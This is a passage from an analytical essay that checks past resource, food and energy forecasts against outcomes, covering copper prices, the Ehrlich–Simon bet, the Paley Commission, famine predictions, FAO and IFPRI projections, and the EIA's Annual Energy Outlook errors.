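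| 2026 (forecast) | about $11,600 |

The last figure assumes 3% inflation and comes from the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2026), which in April forecast an average of $12,000 for the year. The real price fell by about 0.2% a year from 1900 to 2025, but it rose steeply if measured from 1932 or 2002, and it fell steeply between 1970 and 2002. In 2025 the US price was unusually high compared with the world price, because importers feared tariffs. At the world price of $9,947, copper was about 6% cheaper than in 1970.

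Copper's price so far doesn't support the 1972 forecast that most important minerals would become extremely costly, although the forecast date is still decades away. A forecast that copper's real price would stay at its 1970 level would have been within 2% of the actual price in 2025. But it would have been more than three times the actual price in 2002, so such a forecast needs a very wide range around it.

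Even short-range forecasts of metal prices can be far off. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the World Bank raised its forecast of the 2026 copper price by 22%, and of the silver price from $41 to $70 an ounce. Neither metal became much rarer in those six months. The World Bank's October *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) attributed silver's record prices to investors looking for safety and to demand from renewable energy.

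### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each that September. If the basket was worth more after inflation in September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was worth less, they would pay him. All five became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*, Simon had first offered to bet ten times as much.

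The payment implies that the basket lost 58% of its real value. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the fall at 36%. The gap probably comes from using annual average prices instead of September prices. In the annual figures, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by a little under a quarter, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Simon wins on either measure, but Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) points out that nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start if the bet had ended in 1989.

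Tin was also an odd choice for this test, because Simon's challenge concerned raw materials whose prices governments did not control. An international cartel agreement propped up the price of tin until the agreement collapsed in 1985, so part of Simon's winnings came from that collapse.

Simon was clearly lucky in the starting date of his bet with Ehrlich. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed the bet from every starting year between 1900 and 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. Over 25 years, he would have won 59.5% of 84 bets, with an average gain of 15%. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for him.

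These results are weaker evidence for growing scarcity than they appear. The 99 periods overlap so much that they contain only about eleven separate decades, and a fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in eleven about 27% of the time. If a steady upward trend had produced the 12.8% gain over ten years, the gain over 25 years should have been about 35%, but it was 15%. The average is also sensitive to the boom at the end of the data. In a 2009 draft that stopped one year earlier, Kiel and colleagues found an average ten-year gain of 10.5%.

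The design of the basket also helps Ehrlich. If the price of tin doubles and the price of copper halves, $200 in each becomes $500 in total, a gain of 25%, although the two changes are proportionally equal. A basket of volatile metals will therefore often gain value even when prices have no upward trend. Our World in Data avoided this effect by scoring each metal separately over each calendar decade since 1900, which may be why it found a roughly even split. It sides with Simon over the long run, because prices were not much different in 2020 than in 1900, while annual output had grown about 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel.

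Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as if Simon had sold Ehrlich's basket of metals short. They conclude that Ehrlich's side should win more often than not if it chooses its metals carefully. That could be true even if resources aren't running out, because a good investor can profit from price cycles.

Lawn (2010) makes a more basic objection in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, arguing that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another and cannot show whether all of them are becoming scarcer. This is partly right, because real prices would not move if everything people buy became harder to produce at the same rate. But wages would then buy less of everything. Over the twentieth century they came to buy far more, and an hour's work now pays for much more copper than it did in 1900.

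The bet could not test forecasts about things that have no price. Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and fewer species. Simon refused because he considered the trends too far removed from human welfare, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026). Carbon dioxide and temperature rose, so Ehrlich would have won on at least those two.

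### The Paley Commission

The best early test of an official forecast for many minerals at once comes from a US forecast published in 1952. Raw material prices had jumped during the Korean War, and President Harry Truman had asked a commission under William Paley to study the country's needs up to 1975. Its staff projected the growth of the US economy, then how much of each mineral it would use if relative prices stayed the same, allowing for substitution already under way. Cooper (1975), in *Resource Needs Revisited*, compared the projections with consumption in 1972, which was a more normal year than 1975. The commission's wording allows this, since it used 1975 to mean some time in the 1970s.

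The commission expected gross national product to double in 25 years, but it grew by 123% in 22. Faster growth should have required more materials than projected, yet 17 of the 24 projections were too high. Half of the 24 were within 20% of actual consumption, but the average error was 46%.

| | Projected growth, 1950–75 | Actual growth, 1950–72 | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 43% | 31% | +9% |
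| Tin | 18% | −25% | +57% |
| Magnesium | 1,845% | 473% | +239% |
| Aluminium | 291% | 382% | −19% |
| Platinum | 30% | 215% | −59% |
| Coal | 54% | 6% | +45% |
| Natural gas | 142% | 282% | −37% |
| All energy fuels | 97% | 112% | −7% |

Simply assuming that the use of every mineral would double along with the economy would have done almost as well as the commission's detailed projections, with an average error of 50%. When errors are measured in logarithms, which gives less weight to a huge miss like magnesium, the detailed projections were about 20% better than this simple rule. The projection for total energy was good, but only because errors for coal and gas offset each other.

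The copper forecast was also close partly by luck. The commission's forecast of the economy's size was about 10% too low, but its estimate of copper used per unit of output was about 22% too high, so the errors partly offset each other. A reader in 1972 who looked only at the 9% error in consumption would have thought the method much better than it was.

Cooper asked why use fell short. Prices explain some of the shortfall. Between 1950 and 1972 the price of copper rose by 139% and the price of nickel by 216%, while wholesale prices in general rose by 46%, so buyers had good reason to economise. But price changes fit the direction of the error for only 13 of the 24 minerals, barely more than chance. Recycling doesn't explain the shortfall, since the country recovered less scrap than the commission had projected for each of the six metals it made projections for. Imports of finished goods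 replaced some American use of raw materials, but by Cooper's rough calculation exports contained about as much raw material as these imports replaced.

The remaining explanation was technical change. Manufacturers learned to make more from each tonne and to replace one material with another, but the commission had counted only the methods known in 1950. Cooper called technical change "the most important force for change in modern industrial economies". The commission could not claim that its warning had prevented the demand it foresaw, because it had mostly recommended finding new supplies and had done little to encourage using less.

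Its less detailed projections for the non-communist world as a whole, by contrast, underestimated the use of 11 of 15 products, because the world economy grew much faster than almost anyone expected in 1951. Cooper suggests that this demand may have raised prices and so led American firms to save materials. If so, the forecast for the United States was wrong partly because of growth elsewhere, which a study of American factories could not have revealed.

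## Judging forecasts of food production and food prices

In the late 1960s many writers expected the world to run short of food within a decade or two, and popular authors predicted famines, often naming a year. Government agencies and research institutes instead used supply and demand equations to project output and consumption by region. The famine predictions failed badly. Projections of world output have mostly been accurate, though they have tended to be too low, and price projections have been much less accurate.

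### Predictions of famine

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that by 1975 hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare. They proposed rationing food aid the way army doctors ration treatment, and listed India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries they thought aid could not save.

India is the clearest test. It harvested 89 million tonnes of grain and pulses in 1964–65, before droughts cut the next two harvests to 72 and 74 million. The Paddocks wrote just after those droughts. By 1975–76 the harvest was 121 million tonnes, 36% more than in 1964–65, while the population had grown by a little over a quarter. India now exports more rice than any other country. The recovery can't be credited to the book, because India had already bought 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico in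 1966.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". Given that wording, the forecast can't be defended by saying that people heeded the warning. The famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, mainly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about fifty. Adding deaths from ordinary diseases that poor nutrition makes more dangerous would bring the total closer to the forecast, but such deaths were already common before 1968, and Ehrlich was predicting a new disaster.

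According to McCalla and Revoredo, no significant famine since the Second World War has come from a persistent shortfall in supply. This is true only if government policy is to blame for China's famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions. Most historians blame policy, but the harvest also fell steeply for several years.

Lester Brown, an American environmental analyst, made a more careful argument in *Who Will Feed China?* (1995). As Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised, they lost farmland to factories, roads and housing, and ended up importing most of their grain. Brown expected China to follow them and its grain harvest to fall by about a fifth between 1990 and 2030. Even if diets stopped improving, he forecast, China would need to import more than 200 million tonnes a year by 2030, about as much as all exporters sold annually when the book appeared.

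That forecast has four years left to run, but China's harvest has grown by about 70% since 1990. A steady decline towards Brown's figure would have left the harvest 18% below its 1990 level by 2025, so the forecast is currently too low by about half. A forecast of no change would have been closer. Brown did better on imports. China's cereal imports peaked at about 65 million tonnes in 2021, and it also imports about 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mostly for animal feed. Soybeans aren't grain, so they don't count in a strict assessment of the forecast. But the book was roughly right if read as a warning that China would buy enormous amounts of feed abroad.

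This warning is also more likely than the Paddocks' to have helped prevent what it predicted. The book caused an uproar in China, and in a 1996 white paper the government set a target of growing 95% of the country's grain at home. But Chinese governments had worried about depending on foreign grain long before Brown wrote, so the book's influence probably explains only a small part of why the forecast was wrong.

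Brown's later work contains a good short-range warning and a poor long-range one. Brown pointed out in *Outgrowing the Earth* that the world had eaten more grain than it grew for four years in a row, and that stocks were at their lowest in 30 years. When stocks were last that low, in 1972–74, wheat and rice prices doubled. Both prices more than doubled again between 2004 and 2008. In the long-range warning, Brown's Earth Policy Institute expected food production to be far harder to expand in this half-century than in the last, when the grain harvest rose from 631 to 1,835 million tonnes. Farmers added roughly as many tonnes in the next 25 years as they had in those 50.

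### What a good world total can hide

McCalla and Revoredo counted at least 30 quantitative estimates of future world food supply made in the second half of the twentieth century. Most came from FAO and the US Department of Agriculture, and some from other bodies such as the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). The models covered different crops, years and regions, so McCalla and Revoredo could not rank them and instead compared each projection with what later happened.

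FAO and the Department of Agriculture consistently underestimated world production and consumption. Projections 5 to 10 years ahead were more accurate than those 15 to 30 years ahead, and errors were larger for smaller countries and regions. Projections for rich countries were surprisingly poor given how good those countries' data are, perhaps because farm subsidies and trade rules are hard to model. Agencies that made new projections every few years did not generally become more accurate, although FAO's short-term commodity projections improved somewhat.

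The regional errors matter because people mostly use these models to judge particular countries. McCalla and Revoredo give the example of a world projection within 5% of the outcome, in which one region is 25% too low and another 30% too high. With two regions that each produce 100 million tonnes, the figures look like this:

| | Actual output | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 100 | 75 | −25% |
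| Region B | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| World | 200 | 205 | +2.5% |

The typical regional error is 27.5%, eleven times the error in the total. How well the regional errors cancel also depends on the regions producing similar amounts of food. If A produced less than 45% of the world's food, or more than 64%, the total would be off by more than 5%.

Now suppose that each region eats exactly 100 million tonnes, and that the forecaster gets this right. The forecast then implies that region A will import 25 million tonnes and region B will have 30 million to sell, when neither needs to trade. A government relying on it might build ports or set aside food aid for a shortage that doesn't happen. Imports are the difference between consumption and production, both large numbers, so a moderate error in either can make the import forecast badly wrong.

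McCalla and Revoredo think that the quantitative projections beat the famine predictions because the parts of a model have to be consistent with each other. Someone arguing informally can project population growth, soil erosion and water shortage separately and find each alarming. A model that includes prices also has to include how farmers and consumers respond to them. Some early projections held prices constant and showed large food gaps that never appeared.

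### The Global 2000 Report

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked for a study of the world's population, resources and environment up to the end of the century. *The Global 2000 Report* (1980) responded by combining projections from separate models that federal agencies already used. Its food projections for 1970 to 2000, as summarised in *Major Global Modeling Studies*, are specific enough to check against what happened. The figure for people per hectare comes from EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the report.

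| | Projection for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in food output, 1970–2000 | 2.2% a year | About 2.2% a year |
| World population | 6.35 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| People fed per hectare of farmland (2.6 in 1970) | 4 | About 4.1 |
| Food per head, world | +15% | +16% |
| Food per head, developed countries | +21% | About +5% |
| Food per head, developing countries | +9% | About +26% |
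| Real price of food | At least doubles | Wheat fell by about half, rice and maize by more |

The outcomes for food per head are measured in calories, which the report did not use, so small differences between forecast and outcome mean little. The forecast of the world total was very accurate, but the regional forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, much as in McCalla and Revoredo's example. The error for developing countries was more serious because the report had concluded that the outlook for food would be no better for hundreds of millions of very poor people, and worse for many of them.

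The report deserves some credit for one regional forecast, a "calamitous" 19% fall in food per head in Central Africa. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the region's most populous country, the food supply per head fell by about a quarter during the 1990s. But war and the collapse of the state caused much of that fall, and the report had assumed no major disruption of this kind.

The price forecast was the worst miss. If food prices had doubled, wheat in 2000 would have cost more than four times its actual price, so the forecast overstated annual price growth by almost five percentage points. Prices also did not begin to catch up with the forecast late in the century. In FRED's *Global price of Food index* (2026), food prices rose by only 3% between 1992 and 2000, before adjusting for inflation, while US consumer prices rose by 23%.

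People should buy more food when it is cheaper, so for the report to be so right about food output and so wrong about prices, it must have overestimated both how much food people would want at a given price and how much it would cost to produce. The two errors cancelled in the output figure. The report projected how much food people would buy at double the 1970 price. If a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.2%, that projection implies they would have bought about a third more at the real price of wheat in 2000, but they bought only the projected amount. The errors may be smaller than this suggests, since many governments shield their consumers from world prices. Slower economic growth explains some of the missing demand. The report projected that world economic output would rise by 145% between 1975 and 2000, but it only about doubled.

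People need to eat and can eat only so much, so food consumption stays fairly close to population whether food is hard or easy to grow. How hard it is to grow shows up in the price. A good forecast of world food output is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it seems.

The separate models also contradicted one another. The food model projected that the real price of wheat would rise by 2.1% a year, while the economic growth model assumed that it would fall by 0.6% a year over roughly the same period. The growth model's assumption was much closer to what happened, although nobody presented it as a food forecast. The report also projected higher real prices for food, fish, timber, water and energy, and no lower prices for anything else, even though real prices cannot all rise at once. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, the study team noticed this puzzle but had no time to resolve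 it.

### Land, yields and demand

Grain output equals the area harvested times the yield per hectare, and in the long run it has to match what people use. Anyone judging a forecast can therefore check its predictions of area, yield and demand separately.

In the late 1990s IFPRI projected that the world would need about 40% more grain in 2020 than in 1995, and that a larger cultivated area would supply about a fifth of the increase. The figures in the middle column below follow from that projection.

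| World cereals, 1995–2020 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +40% | +58% |
| Area harvested | +7% | +7% |
| Yield per hectare | +31% | +47% |

The land forecast was right, and nearly all of the error was in yields. IFPRI may have misjudged the technology, but stronger demand also raises yields, because farmers respond by using more fertiliser or growing a second crop. Demand was stronger than projected, with roughly half of the extra grain going into ethanol for cars and most of the rest probably feeding animals. The accuracy of the land forecast gives some support to FAO's *Looking ahead in world food and agriculture* (2011), which projects that higher yields will provide most of the growth in output to 2050 and new farmland only a little.

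The accuracy of FAO's 2003 cereal projection depends on whether grain used for ethanol is counted. FAO projected that world cereal use would rise from 1,864 million tonnes in the late 1990s to 2,379 million in 2015 and 2,831 million in 2030. Actual use in 2015 was about 2,540 million tonnes, so the projection was 6% too low. Without the grain used for ethanol, the error almost disappears. Leaving ethanol out is fair when testing how well FAO understood diets and farming, because the projection did not cover biofuels. But someone using the projection to plan farmland or fertiliser factories would have needed a total that included ethanol.

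The reference run of IAASTD, a large international assessment of agricultural science, projected that cereal demand would grow by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2025. Applied to FAO's starting figure of 1,900 million tonnes, that rate gives 2,690 million in 2025. Actual use in the 2025–26 season was about 2,965 million tonnes, according to FAO, so the projection was 9% too low. A naive forecast that extended the 1950–2000 growth rate of about 2.2% a year would have been 9% too high, so the model was no more accurate than this benchmark.

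Projections for 2050 disagree much more, mostly because they start from different figures. Alexandratos's *Critical evaluation of selected projections* compared three of them, from FAO, IFPRI and IIASA. The last column in the table applies each projection's growth to the same starting figure.

| | Cereal use in 2000 (million tonnes) | Projection for 2050 | Growth per year | 2050, starting from 1,900 |
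|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | 1,900 | 3,000 | 0.92% | 3,000 |
| IFPRI | 1,818 | 2,739 | 0.82% | 2,860 |
| IIASA | 2,144 | 3,388 | 0.92% | 3,000 |

The highest projection is 24% above the lowest, but the gap shrinks to 5% if all the projections start from the same level. The models used different figures for world grain use in 2000, even though that year had already passed. IIASA's figure for 2000 was higher than actual use in 2006–08. One possible reason is that some figures counted rice before milling, which removes about a third of its weight. McCalla and Revoredo had likewise found that differences in accuracy came more from the choice of data and commodities than from the design of the models.

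All three projections now look too low. The world's farmers harvested more than 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2025, the amount FAO had projected for 2050. Even without ethanol, use is already about 2,770 million tonnes. Alexandratos found FAO's path close to the data up to 2008, so the gap has mostly opened since then. FAO's 2003 projection was better. Its figure for 2030 was already so high that the 3,000 million tonnes for 2050, projected in 2006, is only 6% above it.

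### Were high food prices the new normal?

Real grain prices fell by more than 30% between 1961 and 2006, then jumped in 2007–08 and again in 2010–11. By 2013, according to Baldos and Hertel's *Debunking the 'new normal'* (2016), the World Bank was calling high and volatile food prices the "new normal", FAO thought the long decline had been reversed, and a joint OECD-FAO outlook described long periods of low prices as "a feature of a bygone era". The usual explanations for higher prices were biofuels, fast growth in developing countries and slowing farm productivity.

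The OECD and FAO had been closer in 2009. Alexandratos reports that their outlook that year put real cereal prices in 2018 at 6% to 19% above the 2003–05 average and well below the 2006–08 average. In 2018, wheat was about 4% above the 2003–05 average, maize 18% and rice 32%, and all three were well below the 2006–08 average. This was a good forecast over nine years. Whether the 2018 prices look high or low depends on which base period is used.

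The second price jump seems to have persuaded people that high prices would last. FAO reasoned in a medium-term outlook for cereals that, because markets respond well to prices, a spike should last no more than two to three years. The 2008 spike did pass that quickly, but another followed almost at once, and by 2013 prices had been high for most of six years. Anyone extrapolating from those years would have concluded that the change was permanent.

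Baldos and Hertel argued that these commentators were overlooking slower changes. They used a deliberately simple model of world crop markets called SIMPLE, and changed one assumption at a time:

1. If population, income and farm productivity all kept growing at their rates of 1961–2006, real crop prices would fall by about 32% between 2006 and 2051, roughly as they had before.
2. Demographers expected population growth to slow from 1.71% to 0.78% a year. Most of the growth would also be in poor countries, where an extra person adds less to world demand for crops. This pushes prices down further.
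3. Income per head would grow faster, at 1.90% instead of 1.44% a year, and people would eat more meat and dairy products. This pushes prices up, but not enough to offset the slower population growth.
4. Biofuels would add modestly to demand. Baldos and Hertel expected less from them than others did, because oil had become cheaper and governments were trimming their support.
5. Total factor productivity in crops would grow by only 0.86% a year, down from 1.50%. This takes away much of the fall in prices but not all of it, leaving a decline of 14%.

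The paper's title overstates the certainty of its results. Prices fell in 65% of the runs that varied the assumptions and the model's parameters together, with a median change of −5% and a 95% interval from −23% to +30%. These results are a reason not to be sure that prices will rise, but only weak evidence that they will fall.

The table shows World Bank prices for four crops, adjusted for inflation using US consumer prices. The last column shows the World Bank's April 2026 forecast, assuming 3% inflation.

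| Real price (2006 = 100) | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 184 | 110 | 180 | 104 | 105 |
| Wheat | 141 | 83 | 154 | 79 | 80 |
| Rice | 144 | 108 | 99 | 84 | 80 |
| Soybeans | 173 | 108 | 173 | 97 | 100 |

Baldos and Hertel were clearly right from 2013 to 2019. In 2021 and 2022, mainly because of the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, maize and soybeans returned to about their 2013 price level and wheat went above it. These causes had nothing to do with the reasons people gave in 2013 for expecting prices to stay high, and the spike again faded within about two years. By 2025 all four crops cost over 40% less in real terms than in 2013.

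Prices have risen somewhat since. FAO's food price index, which covers cereals, meat, dairy products, vegetable oils and sugar, stood at 132.0 in November 2026, 5.4% higher than a year earlier. In October it was still 16.4% below its March 2022 peak (FAO 2026). Fertiliser and fuel have become expensive, which FAO warns could reduce future harvests. That might start another price spike, but three spikes in twenty years have so far not produced a rising trend.

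Wheat, rice, soybeans and maize were 19% to 23% cheaper in 2025 than in 2013 even before correcting for inflation, so their real prices fell whichever measure of inflation one uses. The comparison with 2006 depends on the measure. Before correcting for inflation, wheat's price rose by 27% between 2006 and 2025, rice's by 34%, soybeans' by 54% and maize's by 67%. US consumer prices rose by about 60% over those years, but the World Bank and FAO usually correct food prices with an index of manufactured exports, which has risen much less. With a measure of inflation below 27%, all four crops would have become more expensive in real terms. Baldos and Hertel's forecast starts from 2006, so whether it is on track depends on which measure is used.

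The choice of food index matters too. FAO's index rose by 4.3% in 2025, mainly because of vegetable oils and dairy products, according to BBM Magazine's *FAO food price index edges lower in December* (2026). The World Bank's index, which excludes dairy products, was on course to fall by 6% that year. The same one-year forecast could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on the index used. Over longer periods the two indexes differ less. In April 2026 the World Bank's index was 18% above its 2010 level, according to YCharts' *Food Price Index* (2026). Consumer prices had risen by about half since 2010, so food was over a fifth cheaper in real terms. In 2012 the charity Oxfam had warned that climate change could help to more than double the price of staple foods between 2010 and 2030.

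The institutions were right that the very low food prices of around 2000 would not come back. Real prices in 2025 were still at least a quarter higher than in 2000. But this was not a new insight in 2013, since Alexandratos had noted that the long decline in prices largely stopped by the mid-1980s.

Models differ even more on how climate change will affect prices. Alexandratos found that climate change altered cereal prices in 2050 by between −1% and +10% in IIASA's model, while in IFPRI's it raised the price of rice by about a third, maize by about half and wheat by roughly 100%. The gap comes from how each model calculates the yield losses from warmer weather and how readily it assumes farmers adapt. Differences in climate projections don't explain it, because it remains when both models use similar ones.

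Baldos and Hertel's forecast has 25 years left to run, and it depends most on productivity. In their high-price case, crop productivity grows by only 0.46% a year while population and incomes grow quickly, and prices end 28% above their 2006 level.

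## Judging official energy projections

McCalla and Revoredo had to collect old food projections before they could check them. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has done this work for its own energy projections. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* comes out almost every year and covers up to about 25 years ahead. The main run, until recently called the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force and that tax credits expire on schedule. EIA also publishes its GDP and oil price assumptions, so readers can estimate how much of a miss came from them and how much from the model.

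### Errors at five, ten and fifteen years

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the Reference case of every edition since 1994 with what happened up to 2021. The table shows the average error, ignoring sign, at three horizons, counted from the first year each edition projects. The numbers in brackets show how many editions projected too high.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
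|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 5% (19 of 24) | 11% (18 of 19) | 19% (14 of 14) |
| Electricity sales | 4% (18 of 24) | 9% (14 of 19) | 15% (11 of 14) |
| Natural gas production | 10% (10 of 24) | 18% (9 of 19) | 13% (6 of 14) |
| Crude oil production | 13% (9 of 24) | 23% (4 of 19) | 30% (0 of 14) |
| Real price of imported oil | 54% (10 of 24) | 67% (8 of 19) | 48% (1 of 14) |

Energy use is easier to project than production or prices because, as EIA points out, people keep cars, appliances and industrial equipment for many years. Measured in logarithms, the typical oil price projection was wrong by a factor of about two at both ten and fifteen years. Percentage errors are smaller at fifteen years because they give more weight to overestimates, and the editions that were much too high are mostly too recent to test at that horizon. The gas figures also improve at fifteen years only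 because the worst editions drop out.

EIA publishes its own table of errors by forecast horizon, but the table gives standard deviations, which measure the spread of the errors around their average. For total energy use fifteen years ahead, the standard deviation is 8% but the average error was +19%, so a reader who took 8% as the typical miss would think the projections more than twice as accurate as they were.

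EIA's projections would have been more accurate if each edition had simply assumed that total energy use would stay at its level in the first projected year. The average error after ten years would have been 4% instead of 11%, which gives the actual projections a skill score of about −1.6. This benchmark benefits from hindsight, since American energy use had grown for most of the twentieth century before it levelled off around 2000. A forecaster in 2003 would more naturally have extended the growth of the previous ten years. For the nine editions from 2004 to 2012, that rule missed by 8% on average after ten years, compared with 11% for EIA.

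EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) has charts and a data file instead of error tables, but it shows errors in the same directions. Americans used less energy than EIA had projected, and much less coal. They produced more oil, gas, wind power and solar power than projected.

### The turning points that EIA missed

The price of imported oil fell by about half in 1986, after Saudi Arabia stopped holding back its output. The 1982 to 1985 editions of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* had expected oil prices to stay high or rise further. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, from 2006, gives one set of averages in which the projected oil price was too high in 68% of comparisons and the average error, in either direction, was 53%. Those averages must include the 1980s editions, because the price projections in later editions were mostly too low by 2006. The early editions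 also underestimated energy use, as one would expect when forecasters assume high fuel prices. Based on figures in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008 Retrospective Review*, the 1985 edition's projection of energy use in 1995 was about 4% below the actual level.

EIA then missed the rise in oil prices in the 2000s. Every edition from 1994 to 2008 put the 2008 price too low, by 18% to 72%. Once EIA began projecting high prices, it missed the next fall. The 2009 to 2014 editions all put the 2016 price at more than twice its actual level.

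Shale caused the largest errors in production. Every edition from 1996 to 2012 projected crude oil output for 2015 that was 35% to 46% too low. Before shale, crude output had been one of the easier things to project because it declined slowly and steadily. In EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review*, which covers editions up to 2011, the average error for crude output is 6%, and 62% of the projections are too high. In the 2022 figures, the average error is 19%, and 32% are too high. The error grew because EIA, like Hubbert, projected output without a technology that would soon double it, not because it had become worse at projecting conventional wells.

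The 1997 edition's projection of gas output was 26% too high for 2005 but only 4% too low for 2015. The later projection was close by accident: output at first failed to grow as EIA expected, and then shale gas more than made up the shortfall. Anyone who checked only 2015 would wrongly credit EIA with foresight.

### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

EIA takes a GDP path from an outside vendor, prepares a world oil price path separately, and feeds both into its model, which changes them only slightly. A projection could therefore be wrong because of its inputs even if the model were perfect, or right because the model's errors happened to offset errors in the inputs.

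A first step is to split energy use into GDP and energy intensity, which is energy use per unit of GDP. Energy use is the product of the two, so their errors multiply. The table shows this split for two ten-year projections. The GDP errors are calculated by compounding the growth rates that EIA lists.

| | 1996 edition, for 2005 | 2006 edition, for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | +0.1% | +17% |
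| GDP | −10% | +16% |
| Energy use per unit of GDP | +12% | less than +1% |
| Real oil price in that year | −44% | +14% |

The 1996 edition projected that the country would use 100.3 quadrillion British thermal units in 2005, almost exactly the 100.2 it did use, even though the economy grew about a percentage point a year faster than EIA had assumed and oil cost 80% more. The 2006 edition looks poor, although it projected energy intensity for 2015 correctly. EIA had assumed that the economy would grow 3.1% a year, but it grew 1.7%, mainly because of the 2008 financial crisis.

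Energy use does not rise one for one with GDP, so correcting the GDP figure would also change the energy intensity. We therefore can't yet conclude that the model was bad in 1996 and good in 2006. Properly separating the two kinds of error requires rerunning the old model with the actual GDP and oil prices. A rough estimate needs only two elasticities. For example, we could assume that 1% more GDP raises energy use by 0.5% and that a 1% higher oil price lowers it by 0.05%.

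| 1996 edition, energy use in 2005 | Quadrillion Btu | Error |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 100.3 | +0.1% |
| With actual GDP | 105.9 | +5.7% |
| With actual GDP and oil price | 102.8 | +2.6% |
| Outcome | 100.2 | |

On these assumptions, the model would have been 2.6% too high with correct inputs, but the wrong inputs offset this error. The estimate depends heavily on the first elasticity, with the model's error almost zero at 0.3 and about 8% at 1. For the 2006 edition, the same correction for GDP reduces the overestimate from 17% to about 8%, so the financial crisis explains roughly half of that miss. Outsiders can now assess new editions more accurately by running the current model themselves, since it is open source and, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), takes 11 hours to run.

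Some of the remaining error comes from the assumption that laws will not change. Congress and the regulators kept tightening efficiency standards and extending tax credits for wind and solar power. EIA cites this as one reason its projections of energy intensity were too high in 96% of comparisons. New laws plausibly explain why the projections were too high rather than too low, but they may not account for the whole error. Shale gas displaced coal, and efficient equipment became cheaper, without any change in the law.

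Errors can also cancel within the energy system. Total generation has to match demand, so a modeller who expects too much from one fuel will tend to expect too little from others. EIA overestimated coal-fired generation by 49% on average and underestimated gas, wind and solar, while its projections of total electricity sales were off by only 7%.

In projections of imports, the errors added up instead. The 2005 edition projected that the United States would import a net 6.1 billion barrels of oil and oil products in 2019. The actual figure was 0.24 billion. Overestimated consumption accounts for 2.0 billion barrels of the miss and underestimated crude output for 2.6 billion. Most of the rest came from other liquids, such as those extracted from natural gas. The miss was about 2,400% of the actual figure, but errors in net imports are better measured in barrels, because even a small error is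 a large percentage of an outcome near zero.

### Outdated assumptions

In *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared several decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy and transport. He found that forecasters' core assumptions about how the world would develop accounted for the errors more than the sophistication of their methods did. If those assumptions were wrong, a better model could not make the forecast accurate. Many assumptions were out of date, a problem Ascher called "assumption drag". Specialisation makes this worse because energy forecasters have to borrow population and GDP figures from other forecasters, and those figures may be some years old.

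EIA's oil price assumptions are a good test of this, because EIA changed them sharply between two editions while using essentially the same model. The price rose from $24 a barrel in 2002 to $36 in 2004, but the 2005 edition projected that it would fall back to $25 by 2010 (in 2003 dollars), close to the level EIA had assumed for years. That projection was 62% too low. A year later EIA raised its figure for 2010 to $44 (in 2004 dollars), and the error shrank to 34%.

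However, newer assumptions are not always better. The 2005 edition's projection for 2016 was only 11% too low, while the 2012 edition's was more than three times too high. By 2012 EIA had raised its assumptions to match high prices and projected them forward, just before prices fell. Updating an assumption helps when a change lasts, but if the price swings back, the update can make the forecast worse than keeping the old assumption would have.

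Later reviews support Ascher in part. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey (2002) looked at long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000. Most forecasts made before 1980 were too high, largely because forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficiently the country would use energy after the oil price rises of the 1970s. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey blame the errors more on surprises than on old data. Forecasters can fix outdated assumptions by checking recent figures, but allowing for surprises requires a wider range of forecasts.

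Brian O'Neill and Mausami Desai (2005), in *Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption*, examined EIA's projections from 1982 to 2000. Projections of total energy use were off by only about 4% after 10 to 13 years, but this error was small because errors of more than 15% in GDP and in energy intensity offset each other. The GDP error fits Ascher's account well. Energy intensity, however, is largely an output of the model, so the error in it counts against the view that assumptions alone were to blame. O'Neill and Desai also found no improvement since 1982, although EIA had introduced a more elaborate model in 1994. This is only weak evidence about the new model, because few of its projections could be checked by 2000. Ten-year errors have been larger since then, averaging 11%, though the financial crisis would have caused errors in a simple model too.

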